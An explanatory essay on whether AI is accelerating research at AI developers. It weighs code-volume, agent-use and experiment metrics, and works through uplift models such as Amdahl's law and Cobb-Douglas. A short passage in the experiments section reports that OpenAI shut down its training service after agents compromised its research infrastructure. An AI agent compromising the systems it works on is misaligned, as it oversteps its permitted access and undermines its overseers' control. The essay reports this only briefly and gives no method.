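# Is AI already speeding up progress inside the companies that build it? The evidence and the limits of internal indicators

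## The claim of compressed progress and what would count as seeing it

Large AI developers now use their own models to build the next ones. Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hand much of the programming and a growing part of the experimental work to AI systems, and both companies report that this speeds up their research. Some people expect a much wider compression of progress, in which AI does so much of the work in science and industry that decades of progress at the earlier pace happen in years. Most of the evidence for an early form of this compression comes from the developers, largely as internal indicators. These are figures a company collects about its own work, such as how much code its engineers produce or how its staff think AI affects their productivity.

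In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast a "compressed 21st century". He guessed that AI could bring about in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100, roughly a tenfold speedup. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once what he calls powerful AI arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

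Amodei based his case for a tenfold rise on the history of biology. He estimated that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress, and many of them are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Small numbers of researchers made these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. If a lack of talent was limiting progress, much more talent should help. Amodei did not go much beyond tenfold because experiments on cells and animals take time and some discoveries have to wait for others, and he was "very skeptical" of a century's progress in one year. He was less confident about economic growth than about technology, because laws, habits and governments constrain growth.

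Two years later, the developers began to report what looks like the start of compressed progress. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* announced that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that such tools seemed to be meaningfully accelerating its research.

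These claims are smaller than the forecast and concern a different field. Amodei was writing about biology after the arrival of an AI that outperforms Nobel laureates, while the companies are describing AI research done with systems that still take direction. The two are connected because progress might be compressed in AI first. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that some economic models predict many years of AI progress at the current rate would fit into months once AI agents automate AI research. Anthropic expects that systems with those skills could then begin to transform other sciences.

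Discussions of whether AI is speeding up progress often conflate three questions: whether people at the developers produce more, whether AI research advances faster, and whether science and the economy advance faster. Evidence on one settles little about the others. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as they did in 2024, which bears directly on the first question. But new models could still arrive at the old pace if something other than code is the constraint, and models could improve twice as fast for years while drugs took as long as ever to reach patients.

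### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training run, a long computation in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's internal numbers. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

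An improvement usually starts as an idea, such as a new training method. The team has to write an evaluation that measures whether it helps, build the software to test it at scale, and catch bugs and unsafe behaviour along the way. If the idea passes these tests, it goes into a main training run. OpenAI points out that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

Both the experiments and the final run need chips. Someone also has to decide which problems get the chips, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic thinks humans still have the advantage in this kind of judgement, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

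The AI systems that do the rest are mostly agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running code and using tools, with limited human input. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company says it would normally take two to three days of work.

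The "two to three days" is an estimate of how long the work would have taken without the AI tools. Every claim that AI speeds something up depends on a counterfactual like this, which researchers have to estimate because no one can observe it directly. They can ask the people involved, who may guess badly, or look at how fast the same company worked before, but other things will have changed since then. OpenAI, for instance, reports that its researchers run more experiments than in 2025, but adds that its available computing power has also grown significantly.

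They can also run a trial that forbids AI on randomly chosen tasks, but this has become hard to do. When METR (2026) tried it with software developers, one admitted to holding back any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, for fear of having to do it by hand. A trial without those tasks misses the work where AI helps most. Some work has no slower version to compare with, because nobody would have attempted it without AI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

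### From AI use to wider progress

Inferring compressed progress from a developer's internal indicators involves a chain of steps: people use AI, they write code faster, they get more research done, the company's AI progress speeds up, its models become more capable, and those models speed up progress elsewhere. Any step can fail or pass on only part of the gain from the one before.

AI use is easy to count, but it doesn't guarantee faster work, because someone still has to write the instructions, wait, read the output and fix it. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites an early-2025 trial in which open-source developers worked more slowly with AI while believing that it had made them faster. A more useful measure is the coding speed-up, which is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI than without it. It can't be calculated from the total amount of code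 alone, because people change how much time they spend coding when coding gets faster. A programmer who codes four times as fast and doubles her coding hours produces eight times as much code, as does a colleague who codes eight times as fast without changing his hours.

The next quantity is researcher uplift, which is how many times more useful research output a person produces with AI than without it, across all tasks, including reading, meetings and thinking as well as coding. People use "uplift" and "productivity" for several different quantities, and *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between them. An uplift of four might mean that AI is as valuable as having every employee work four times faster at everything. It might mean that AI is as valuable as having four times as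 many staff, which is a good deal less valuable because colleagues have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence. Or it might mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

That last reading is the loosest, because people choose their tasks with AI in mind. Kwa describes colleagues at METR generating code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If an agent builds that tool in one hour instead of 20, the task goes 20 times faster, but the tool adds very little to the research. AI-written code may also be longer than human code that does the same thing, so part of any rise in lines of code may be padding.

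Even when all the code is worth having, coding is only part of the job. The part of a process that has not sped up, and therefore limits the whole, is the bottleneck, and a rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the size of the limit. If a share *p* of the original time goes on a part that becomes *s* times faster, then the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project of ten hours, five of them coding and five of them everything else. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes five and a half hours and goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding becomes instantaneous, the project takes five hours. It has gone twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding can make it go faster than that.

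Anthropic has already run into this, with human review becoming a new bottleneck as more code moved around the company. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort for the same reason. The simple calculation assumes that people do the same mix of work before and after, which is probably too strict for research. A team that can produce code with little effort might try three approaches instead of spending a week arguing about which to try. So the factor of two is a limit for a fixed mix of work, and how much it constrains progress in practice depends on how well extra code can substitute for researchers' other work.

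Even if researchers get much more done, the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster a developer's AI progress runs because of AI, given its computing power and other inputs, will be smaller than the researcher uplift. Ideas need testing, and the tests need chips that faster staff do not create. Redwood Research's best guess is that staff working four times faster at everything would make AI progress go about 1.75 times as fast, because experiments depend on computing power nearly as much as on labour and about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs anyway. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would at first take a researcher uplift of between four and nine. Both calculations rest on rough assumptions about how labour and computing power combine, but both find that the speed-up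 is smaller than the uplift. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also discounted informal staff estimates at Anthropic, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as an acceleration of the company.

Anthropic's safety policy has perhaps the most explicit account of what would count as a large research speed-up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company must see, or expect, two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. The baseline is demanding because it includes the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Under the policy, doubled progress "is not the same idea" as doubled researcher productivity.

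The words "or expect" allow a company to count progress it has not yet observed. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. There is a decent reason to allow this, because, as Zinner points out, the research behind better test scores is already over by the time the scores reveal a faster trend. But such a determination is partly a forecast, and outsiders cannot check it as they could a measurement.

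More capable models do not prove a research speed-up either, since progress can quicken for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An idea like that can speed up progress whether or not AI helped researchers find it. Conversely, a research speed-up may produce smaller and smaller gains in capability over time, because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. The usual measures also favour tasks with clear answers. Ben Lorica (2026) raises this concern about METR's study of Anthropic in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writing that it is unclear how well the findings carry over to messier real-world work.

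The step from capable models to wider progress is the longest. Amodei listed what could limit it: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, but not all. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, worried about the "very, very narrow pipes" through which today's institutions push new drug candidates. Amdahl's law applies here too, on a larger scale. If AI made drug discovery instantaneous but left clinical trials as they are, patients would still wait for the trials.

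### Why look inside the developers first

If AI speeds up research anywhere, the effect should appear first at the companies that develop it. Their staff get the newest models before anyone else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the productivity gains METR described in November 2026 came from internal models that Anthropic had not released, the latest of which finished training that autumn. The developers' work is also mostly software, so agents can do much of it without acting in the physical world, and researchers can often test within hours whether a change has helped. Few other employers have as much computing power, both for running agents and for testing what they produce.

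Most other workplaces lack those advantages. A biology laboratory uses the models sold to the public, waits for its cells to grow, and may have no automatic way of scoring a result. A strong effect at Anthropic or OpenAI therefore shows roughly what AI does under the best conditions available, and the effect elsewhere will probably be smaller, at least for a while. A weak effect would arguably have been more informative, because if AI could not speed up programming at the companies that make it, it would be hard to see why it should transform pharmaceutical research.

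Developers measure their own progress, and they have commercial reasons to look both advanced and responsible. Axios called Anthropic's announcements about AI building itself "a positioning play", but added that this does not make the admission less real. Outside checks also have limits. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews, then redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

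## Records of code, agent use and experiments

Software companies automatically log every change to their code, and AI developers also log what their agents do and how many experiments their researchers run. These logs supply the figures people cite most often as signs that AI research is speeding up. Unlike surveys of how productive staff feel, they don't depend on anyone's memory. But they measure activity without showing how much of it was useful.

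### Merged code at Anthropic

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the share was over 80% by May. Merged lines per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. They reached 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of that year, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, according to the quarterly figures Kwa gives.

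Anthropic gives the baseline for its eightfold figure as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The choice can't change the result very much. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, and even if all of 2025 had matched its final quarter, the five-year average would be only about 1.3 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also switches between engineers "on average" and "the typical engineer", which could matter more if a few people running many agents produce a large part of the code.

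Newer figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and that engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If this is the same measure as in June, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising less than 50% in the previous quarter.

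That may have happened, since new models arrived over the summer, but Anthropic may also have counted something different. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without human edits. It warns investors that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy.

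Even if the count is right, it is hard to interpret as a measure of productivity, because engineers who were already working with agents in the spring would have had to get five times as much done by the summer.

### The share of code that AI writes

Other companies also publish the share of their new code that AI generates. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put his company's share at around 25%, then at over 30%. By April 2026 it was 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Russian technology company Yandex reported 90% of new lines for November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

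Yandex and Anthropic have about the same share of AI-written code, but this doesn't show that AI has sped up their work equally. The share measures only how the lines divide between people and AI, not how many lines there are, how long they took or whether anyone needed them.

Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours a week on code and produces 1,000 lines, 50 of them from an autocomplete tool. After she gets an agent, she still writes 300 lines herself, which takes about six hours at her old pace. She spends the other 14 hours giving the agent instructions, reading its code and fixing it. The agent contributes 1,200 lines, but it uses three lines where she would have used two, so its output is equivalent to 800 of her lines. Of those 800, 60 go into a dashboard that nobody opens.

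| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on code | 20 | 20 |
| Hand-written lines | 950 | 300 |
| AI-written lines | 50 | 1,200 |
| AI's share of lines | 5% | 80% |
| All lines | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Output in lines of the old length | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Useful output | 1,000 | 1,040 |

AI's share has risen from 5% to 80%, while her useful output has risen by 4%. With a better agent that needed only two hours of supervision, her useful output could have been several times as large at the same AI share.

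Output can also change a lot while the share of code written by AI changes little. Between May and September 2026, Claude's share at Anthropic rose from just over 80% to just over 90%, while the reported volume of code per engineer rose from 8 to 45 times the 2024 level. A share can't exceed 100%, so it stops being informative once AI writes most of the code.

Pichai also no longer considers the percentage of code written by AI meaningful, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, and he offers other numbers. In the four weeks after Google launched Argon, which its engineers use for coding, they submitted 30% more changes, while rollbacks, where someone has to undo a change, fell by a third. If both numbers are totals, the proportion of changes that engineers had to undo roughly halved. These numbers are better evidence than the share of code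 AI writes, because padding and careless work would tend to raise rollbacks. But some faults take longer than four weeks to appear. AI also already wrote most of Google's new code before the launch, so the comparison measures the gain from a newer tool, not from having AI at all.

### Problems with counting lines

A company that reports the share of its code written by AI must first decide which lines to count. The code-quality company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals how much of their code AI had "generated or significantly assisted" in 2025, and the average answer was 42%. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命* says Google's figure covers code that AI created or drafted, so an engineer may have rewritten some of it. Google's Smart Paste tool, which adapts pasted code to the code around it, accounts for over 1% of the company's new code. Those lines could be credited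 to the engineer, the model or whoever wrote the original.

Anthropic probably undercounts Claude's share. It acknowledges that its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and that the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person typed. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Staff are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than before they had agents, and one employee had written none for about five months. Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more even before the September figure, though they also counted scripts and experimental code that engineers never merge.

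Figures per person depend on which people the company counts. Kwa notes that the June data define an active contributor as anyone who authored merged code in the previous twelve months. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that a company study of its own workforce found that managers' code submissions had doubled and that other staff outside engineering were writing more code. Occasional coders would normally lower the average, so the eightfold rise may understate the increase among full-time engineers. It would overstate that increase if many occasional coders had stopped coding and dropped out of the count, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

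The prospectus figure could instead be too high. It is an average per engineer, which would be inflated if Anthropic divided all the new code, including what managers and lawyers produced, by the number of engineers alone.

The best available numbers on how much AI pads code come from ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial, who did some tasks with AI and others without it. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4 when divided by 1.83, and to about 3.1 when divided by the top of the interval. These corrections are rough because the models have changed a good deal since early 2025.

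One way to avoid counting poor code is to check whether code lasts. In a blind test on 29,000 of its developers, Google compared its general model Gemini 2.5 Pro with a custom model trained on Google's internal code. The share of AI-written lines still in place and unmodified after 14 days was 16.8% higher with the custom model. This measure excludes code that somebody soon has to fix, but it still counts padding, because harmless but pointless lines can stay in a codebase for years.

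Line counts also include work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to them for four years, so they were probably worth much less than four years' pay.

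It may also have become easier to get code merged. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, and human reviewers have far more code to review than they did in 2024, so some code may get less human attention than it once would have. The automated reviewer does seem useful. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

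METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives some idea of how loosely lines of code track work. It compares the number of lines one technical staff member committed (recorded as finished changes) each day in January with estimates of how many minutes that day's agent tasks would have taken a person. The line count explained about 46% of the variation in these estimates. The match is imperfect because lines differ in difficulty, some code never gets committed, and people often commit code on a different day from the one when they did the work.

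This was one person in one month, and the time estimates were uncertain. Some of the mismatch, such as code that lands a day late, would average out over a quarter and hundreds of engineers. But a steady shift towards easier code would persist, and such a shift is more likely when code takes little effort to produce.

The volume of code has also grown far outside the companies that develop AI. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. It seems very unlikely that programmers became 14 times as productive in that time.

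### Agent use

OpenAI has published more about its agents than about its code. In mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation a day through coding agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reads the company's chart as showing a median of about $50 in April and $150 in June. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

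These are customers' prices, and The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays to run the agents. The figure can therefore rise because researchers do more with agents or because they switch to a model with a higher list price. It measures an input, so an agent that spends a day making no progress can add as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug.

Counting the text that agents generate avoids the problem of prices, but it still doesn't measure how much work gets done. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports output in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model produces. The median user in the research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The rise was 27-fold in engineering, 13-fold in the legal department and 32-fold in customer support, where staff presumably did not resolve 32 times as many complaints.

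Anthropic's internal use of AI, valued at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, since April 2026. Business Standard reports that this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Reported code per engineer rose about eightfold between the first and third quarters. The two periods don't match exactly and Anthropic was hiring throughout, but use almost certainly grew much faster than code. Agents may have moved into other useful work, since the company also has Claude run experiments and process training data, or each additional dollar of use may have achieved less than the last, but the spending record can't distinguish between these explanations.

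The spending is still some evidence that agents are useful. Chips that run agents for staff can't serve paying customers or train the next model at the same time, so a company that keeps giving its employees more of this computing power must think the results are worth it.

OpenAI also reports how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that the figure is running time, equal to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, and that several agents often run at once. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it as more than three days of research output for each day that a human researcher works. In eight hours of running time, an agent might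 do a week of a person's work or ten minutes of it. The gap between the median researcher and the heaviest users also suggests that a minority of researchers accounts for much of the total.

At Anthropic, agent hours passed human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to the company's workforce study. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's summary of the findings. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, six agent-hours contain little more than one hour of activity. Another press account, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), makes the weaker claim that waiting for people accounts for 80% of the delays, rather than of session time.

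On either account, people can't keep up with their agents. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs far less per hour than an idle engineer. Agents can be idle often and still bring a large benefit, or be busy and bring a small one.

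### Experiments and requests for help

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than the amount of code. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose over the same period, but so did the company's computing power, and doubling the chips per researcher can double the number of experiments without any help from agents. Researchers can also raise the count by running many small tests instead of one large one.

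Experiments per person peaked in August, while OpenAI was holding back work on its most capable model. On 20 July the company had temporarily shut down the service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. New restrictions on Astra followed on 7 August. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, and researchers moved enough work to other models to make up about 85% of the drop. The count of experiments can't be used to separate those that advance the frontier from those that researchers run on an older model because the new one is off limits.

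The decline in requests for help is less dramatic but in some ways more convincing. Researchers at OpenAI posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support from other teams, and as far as the company knows they didn't take their questions to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Longer code and additional chips would not cause this decline, and researchers who run more experiments should, if anything, have more problems to ask about.

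Better documentation or more reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions in the help channel, but OpenAI's records of agent use fit the simpler explanation that researchers now take these problems to agents. In January researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they used them notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, though still very little for high-level planning. Agents probably now solve a kind of problem that used to take up the time of both the person asking and the person answering. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours this saves, and troubleshooting is only one of the things that hold up research.

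### The case for taking the records seriously

Both companies warn against reading too much into their numbers. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. OpenAI thinks the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its individual metrics. It adds that its records cover most, but not all, agent use, and that its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It thinks agents' success rate on their tasks may be a better guide, but says this is harder to validate.

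Anthropic nevertheless thinks the rise in code indicates an acceleration, partly because it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which would encourage them to let agents pad the code. But agents can write long-winded code without that incentive, and Kwa raises the possibility that people build things they don't need because building has become fun. Since June the company has also had a reason to publicise the number. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* treats the 45-fold figure as part of Anthropic's pitch to investors that it is highly productive, and the figure also advertises the coding agent that the company sells. Securities law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the count itself is probably honest, but an honest count can still make the company look more productive than it is.

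The timing is stronger evidence. Code per engineer was flat for four years, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it for engineers to copy. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Hiring or a reorganisation would be unlikely to produce both changes at those times, so AI very probably caused the increase.

The timing also limits how much of the rise can be padding. Kwa argues that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, so most of the switch from concise human code to wordier AI code had already happened. Output per person then more than tripled in two quarters. For padding to explain that increase, the newer models would have to be about three times as wordy as their predecessors, and he has heard that they are not much wordier. He allows that code could bloat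 further once researchers no longer have time to read it.

The size of the June figure helps for the same reason. An increase of 50%, as in the example of the programmer, could easily be all padding and unwanted dashboards, but an eightfold increase is much harder to attribute entirely to them. This argument doesn't apply to the 45-fold figure, because such a large increase in so short a time is a sign that lines have become so easy to produce that counting them doesn't measure much. After a correction for length, the June figure suggests that Anthropic's engineers were merging perhaps three to four and a half times as much functionality per person as in 2024, including some they would never have bothered to write by hand.

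## How much more code speeds up research

Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code by mid-2026 as in 2024, but writing code is only part of research. In a July 2026 note on METR's website, Kwa used this increase to estimate researcher uplift, in the strict sense of everyone working faster at everything. He concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He says the assumptions and conclusion are his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

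### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. His simplest model combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists often use to describe how inputs turn into output:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of their time researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median answer when he asks people what seems reasonable.

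In this model, the best way to split one's time doesn't depend on how fast either kind of work goes. A researcher who spent half her week coding before AI should still spend half of it coding when coding gets faster. Her other work stays as it was, and all of the rise in her code comes from speed. If her code rises by a factor of *M*, her research output rises by a factor of

*U* = *M*^*β*

For eight times the code and half the time, research output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, because each doubling of code multiplies output by about 1.4 and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

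This is more than the factor of two that Amdahl's law allows for a fixed mix of work, because researchers in the Cobb-Douglas model can use extra code in place of other work.

How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, a number that says how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero it can't do so at all, as with left and right shoes. At one, the general formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas case. At high values the inputs are more like butter and margarine, and a researcher can replace most of one with the other. If *g* is the coding speed-up, and researchers split their time in the best way both before and after AI, then

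*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ* − 1))

The rise in code is the coding speed-up multiplied by the change in coding hours, and the hours change by a factor of (*g*/*U*)^(*σ* − 1). This gives a second equation:

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Anthropic has published *M* but not *g* or *σ*. For any assumed *σ*, however, the two equations determine both the coding speed-up and the uplift. Take *σ* = 2, with half the time on coding. The first equation becomes *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and the second becomes 8 = *g*²/*U*. Together they give *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so coding is about 4.8 times faster and the uplift is about 2.9. Kwa repeats the calculation for other elasticities:

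| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

As σ ranges from 0.5 to 2, the coding speed-up varies almost fivefold, but the uplift stays within about 3% of 2.83. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a chart with a short explanation, attributes this to two effects that nearly cancel each other out.

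If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have as much of it as they can use and spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in a sixth of their working time, they must be coding 23 times faster. The extra code is worth little, but they gain a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount. Each extra line is then worth more, but they have a smaller speed-up to benefit from.

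The cancellation is a coincidence that depends on code rising about eightfold. It is almost exact when code rises by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of *e*) and fails for much larger rises. With the 45-fold figure from Anthropic's prospectus, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 at an elasticity of 2. So even if the 45-fold figure is correct, one can infer much less from it than from the eightfold figure without knowing how well code substitutes for other work.

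An eightfold rise in code also rules out the case where code can't substitute for other work at all. Suppose every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding becomes instantaneous. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding can now spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it. That requires only twice as much code, so an eightfold rise is impossible unless they write code that serves no purpose.

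Kwa thinks that coding is less than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or above. Claude Code sessions of seven METR staff from January 2026 offer some support for the lower coding speed-up. METR had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and found time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. These estimates cover only tasks people gave to an agent, at another organisation and with older models, but they fit a fivefold or eightfold coding speed-up better than a 23-fold one.

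The argument works only if researchers divide their time sensibly. Someone already convinced that research can't make use of eight times as much code could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing more code than is good for their research. The line count alone doesn't show which conclusion is right. Records of how researchers spend their time would help, because a large shift towards coding means either that code is a good substitute for other work or that people are coding too much.

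### What could lower the estimate

AI probably speeds up some code much more than the rest. To allow for this, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If agents make throwaway scripts eight times faster to write, they make delicate training code only twice as fast to write. He also assumes that the two kinds of code are hard to substitute for each other. Under these assumptions, many of the new lines are low-stakes, and the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7 if low-stakes work took up 30% to 90% of coding time before AI.

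The appendix that sets out this model seems to contain a small mistake. Its weights for the two kinds of code match its assumption about how researchers used to split their coding time only if the split was even. Weights that match the assumption give 2.4 to 2.8 for the same cases, so the conclusion doesn't change much.

Longer code matters more. Kwa's correction for length shrinks the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1 in this model and to 2.1 with his simplest formula. That formula gives an uplift below two whenever useful code has risen less than fourfold, which would be the case if padding and code of little value accounted for more than a factor of two in the eightfold rise.

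Researchers also write code that works but adds little to the research. Kwa gives the example of colleagues redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He thinks such code has some value, because people choose to spend time on it. If an agent does in one hour what would have taken 25 hours by hand, and the person considers that hour as well spent as an hour of writing core code by hand, then the result is worth at least one hour of core work, a twenty-fifth of the time it would have taken by hand. The general formula already allows for some of this, since additional code becomes less valuable when it is a poor substitute for other work. Kwa thinks a further discount is justified only if people produce more marginal code than the formula predicts.

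In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that this could only be true if the quality of Anthropic's committed code had collapsed, since developers remain responsible for what they submit. But well-written code can still be of little use, and reviewers may check that a change works without asking whether anyone needed it.

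In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

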